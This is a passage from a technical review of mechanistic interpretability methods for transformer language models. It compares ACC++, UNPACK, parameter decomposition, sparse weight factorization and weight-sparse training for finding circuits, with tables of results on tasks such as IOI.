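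Some large weights are helpful. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better than size does. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, although helpful and harmful weights overlapped in the middle of the effectiveness range.

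Individual paths can also cancel each other. One feature is active mainly on newline tokens, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly offsets these weights, so their sum is roughly constant. The feature is selective because negative weights from other whitespace tokens prevent it from responding where attention would otherwise activate it. A list of the largest positive connections would not show this mechanism.

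The distribution of effectiveness has no gap between used and unused weights, so it provides no natural threshold. Turner, Wu and Batson found that removing the least effective 70% of weights added about 0.01 nats to a test loss of 3.38, and removing 85% added about 0.07. Even then, tens of millions of weights remain. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average. Preserving 90% of the total benefit of the helpful weights would require keeping an estimated 2.4% of all weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

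This evidence applies only indirectly to edges between heads, because a one-layer model has no such edges. But the cause is the same, and the Composition Score cannot discount unused directions.

Measuring effectiveness took about 537 million tokens even for this tiny model. A cheaper correction for heads would be to weight the earlier head's directions by how much it uses them. If $m$ is the attention-weighted average that the earlier head picks up and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[mm^T]$, then

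$$\|W^r W_{OV}^w \Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\|W^r W_{OV}^w m\|^2\right]$$

The left side is the numerator of the Composition Score with one extra factor, and the right side is the average squared length of the product's output vector. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly weights its comparisons of heads' subspaces by the variation in activations. The correction requires ordinary text but no specific task. It would remove directions the earlier head never writes, but not those it writes only when the later head does not use them.

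### Tracing attention on a single prompt

Running the model on one prompt supplies the missing inputs, and because the residual stream is additive, each contribution can be traced to its source. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) used this to explain attention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's earlier graphs connected features but held attention patterns fixed. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", such a graph showed that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention, but not why it attended there.

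If the stream vectors on the query side and the key side are both sums of features, the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues got the features by training sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions, one for every layer. They found that the heads that attend to "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of a selected group of heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. An edge for matching repeated tokens would therefore explain only part of why these heads attend to "Sally".

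The sum over pairs explains the attention score at each position, but not how the softmax weighs positions against each other. Finding an important reason why a head did *not* attend to a position still requires manual inspection.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the softmax and don't need to train any additional networks. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends from one token to another on a particular prompt:

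1. Split the stream vector at the attending token into the outputs of the embeddings, earlier heads and MLPs.
2. Project each output onto each singular direction on the query side of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of an output and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove candidates from the largest down, recomputing the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

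The removed candidates become query edges. The same steps on the other side of the QK matrix give the key edges. The full trace begins with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, repeating the procedure for each attention head it reaches.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the outputs come from 108 earlier heads, nine MLPs and the embedding. With 64 directions each, that makes about 7,500 candidates on the query side alone. Using the attention weight after the softmax helps to narrow them down. For example, a signal that adds 5 to the score of every position has no effect on attention, so the method should discard it. An earlier version used a linear approximation instead and gave much larger graphs:

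| Model and task | Edges, earlier version | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 639 | 154 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 594 | 81 |
| Pythia-160M, IOI | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 7,086 | 215 |

These are averages over prompts. Most signals ACC++ finds use a single direction of the later head's QK matrix, which supports Merullo and colleagues' view that heads can communicate through narrow channels.

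ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by rotating the stream vectors instead of the QK matrix, so each head keeps a single QK matrix. This is possible because, if a head's query weights have full rank, then for any query, including the rotated one, some stream vector produces it. A similar adjustment accounts for the bias terms that the weight scores omit.

The graphs also vary from prompt to prompt. For IOI sentences, the connections in GPT-2 small depend strongly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M are more sensitive to small changes in wording. So a circuit averaged over many sentences may combine several mechanisms, and a weight-based graph would have to contain all of them.

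The method needs only one forward pass per prompt, but it explains only where heads attend. It leaves out value connections, such as those from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. A signal that affects where a head attends may not affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals from the running model and often found a measurable effect on the IOI task, but the tracing criterion doesn't guarantee one.

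The attention threshold is the only setting left to choose. Lowering it makes the graph larger, because more signals have to be removed before the attention weight falls far enough. Franco and colleagues provide default values. Combining the graphs of many prompts would require another cut-off for how often an edge has to appear.

### Ranking the IOI connections

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces all three types of connection and includes the MLPs. It treats heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation. A head selects positions and adds up their values, and an MLP selects neurons and adds up the vectors they write. The paper's method, UNPACK, runs the model once and then holds all these selections fixed.

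The score of the predicted token is then a sum of contributions from components. The method treats these contributions as credit and passes it backwards. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, according to how much each supplied, and splits each position's share equally among the query, key and value connections. Within each third, earlier components receive credit in proportion to how much they contributed to that query, key or value. The method treats an MLP's neurons the same way, and continues until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

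Nothing in the model requires the equal thirds, so credit is more useful for ranking edges of the same type than for comparing edges of different types, such as query and value edges.

To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues restarted the procedure at the heads of the IOI circuit on 100 prompts. They ranked the earlier heads by credit and recorded where the expected class appeared:

| Later heads | Connection | Earlier heads | Median rank | Tests in which they appear |
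|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Key | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |
| Name-mover | Key | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |

The first four rows are the three connections that Wang and colleagues established by path patching, with the value connection split into two rows by the class of the earlier head. The last row is for comparison. As expected, the S-inhibition heads rank high for the name-movers' queries but not for their keys. These results clearly improve on the Projection Kernel, whose top 20 omitted the value connections into the S-inhibition heads.

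However, the ranking leaves out all heads in layer 0. Two of the three duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in that layer, so the test could find only 3.0. Including layer 0 makes some of the ranks worse. Chen and colleagues suspected that layer 0's components act like a bias term and contribute to every prompt, whether or not the task is present.

They tested this by comparing the IOI sentences with matched sentences that contain three different names. Components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched sentences, while the strongest components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. Components in layer 0 hardly changed. Known components in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, dropped by only about 15 points, so the comparison doesn't distinguish them from components outside the circuit. The comparison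 also requires a second set of prompts, and the researchers had no suitable set for the greater-than task.

Chen and colleagues also compared the strength of each component's connections with the damage from cutting them, using Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The rank correlation within layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. This supports the scores in general but doesn't validate individual edges, because the test added up each component's connections to all later heads or all later MLPs.

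Listing complete paths requires a cut-off, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer. UNPACK drops any share of credit below 0.001 and limits how many paths it keeps, so it can lose a path made up of many small contributions. It also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constant. Its main limitation is that credit measures what a component contributed on a given run, so removing a component with high credit may change nothing if another head can do the same job.

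### Computations spread over several heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits every weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into learned rank-1 pieces, each of which can span several heads. Training aims for a set in which the model needs only a few pieces at any token and can do without any combination of the others, including the most damaging one. Unlike singular vectors, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

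In layer 1, the method found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which form 720 pairs. The static interaction strength measures how strongly a pair can affect attention in head $h$ when the two tokens are $\tau$ positions apart:

$$\left(\|v_Q\| \, u_Q^h\right)^T R_\tau \left(\|v_K\| \, u_K^h\right)$$

Here $v_Q$ and $v_K$ are the directions that the two pieces read from the stream, and $u_Q^h$ and $u_K^h$ are the vectors they add to the query and key of head $h$. Everything in this formula comes from the weights except the sign, which the method takes from the average activity of each piece on real text.

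The data-dependent interaction strength replaces the length $\|v_Q\|$ with the dot product of $v_Q$ and the stream vector at the query token, and $\|v_K\|$ with the dot product of $v_K$ and the stream vector at the key token. Its sum over all pairs is the head's attention score, apart from anything the decomposition misses. A pair with high static strength but almost no data-dependent strength on real text may be a case of interference.

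Head 1 of this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, as an ordinary previous-token head would. One query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances in several of the layer's heads. Switching off the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. A graph of heads would probably show one previous-token head and several weaker ones, but not the mechanism they share.

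The heads read largely different parts of the stream at the token they attend to, so they are not simply copies of each other. The same query piece also interacts with a different key piece that is active on punctuation and line breaks. That interaction is strongest at longer distances and draws attention to the last boundary in the text. A single head can therefore take part in several behaviours and share each of them with other heads.

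Both measures describe how queries and keys interact within one attention layer. They don't replace the scores for edges from earlier heads, and the paper uses gradients to connect pieces in different layers.

The decomposition also has to be trained, and it is only approximate. Keeping only the pieces judged important at each token raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8–12% of its training. The pieces judged unimportant are not always safe to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, and 25 after 160 steps.

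The loss seems fairly insensitive to the importance cut-off. Importance runs from 0 to 1, and raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 increased the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. The pairs still need a separate cut-off, and the paper simply highlights the ten with the largest static strength.

### Factoring an existing model into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper decomposition. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few entries of its input and writes to a few entries of its output. For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the method minimises the error on typical activations $h$, here written as rows:

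$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|hW - hAB\|^2\right]$$

Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small with low error took a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for the trained alternatives. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices was harder because the errors accumulate. Training the nonzero entries further on 16.4 million tokens lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. This training makes the replacement a better language model, but afterward its units no longer come directly from the original weights.

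A version that uses no text minimises $\|W - AB\|_F$ instead. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, it had a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the version fitted to activations gave better predictions at high sparsity, because it put its limited capacity into directions that the model uses.

Yan and colleagues report that their circuits need fewer connections than those from the trained alternatives or from an exact singular value decomposition. They count every nonzero entry as a connection, which favours a method designed to have few nonzero entries. The MLP matrix they replaced has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so one singular component counts as 3,840 connections.

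One still has to choose how sparse to make the factors and how many units to keep for a given task. Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on the task, so finding a circuit requires prompts even in the version that builds its units without text.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

A more radical solution is to train a model that has few connections from the start. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The nodes of their circuits are individual neurons and individual channels of attention heads or the residual stream, and each nonzero weight is an edge. An absent connection has a weight of exactly zero, so identifying it doesn't require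 a null distribution.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers learned which nodes to keep, making the circuit as small as possible while holding its task loss at a target, usually 0.15. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and a head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value.

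The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Someone who started from these parts could check every edge and might not need prompts to find the right ones. This advantage shrinks as the task becomes more complex. In a circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts that the simplified circuit leaves out add 1,217 more. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without task data.

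They also used the nesting circuit to predict errors. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and their circuits may not match those of an existing model. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type. This suggests that the two models represent the quotation mark in related ways, but it doesn't show that they use the same connections.

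A small circuit with a low loss can still misrepresent the sparse model. Turner, Wu and Batson cite a replication by Drori in which weight-sparse circuits were small and easy to interpret but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Like other thresholds based on behaviour, the target loss therefore determines when pruning stops but doesn't establish that the model uses the remaining connections.
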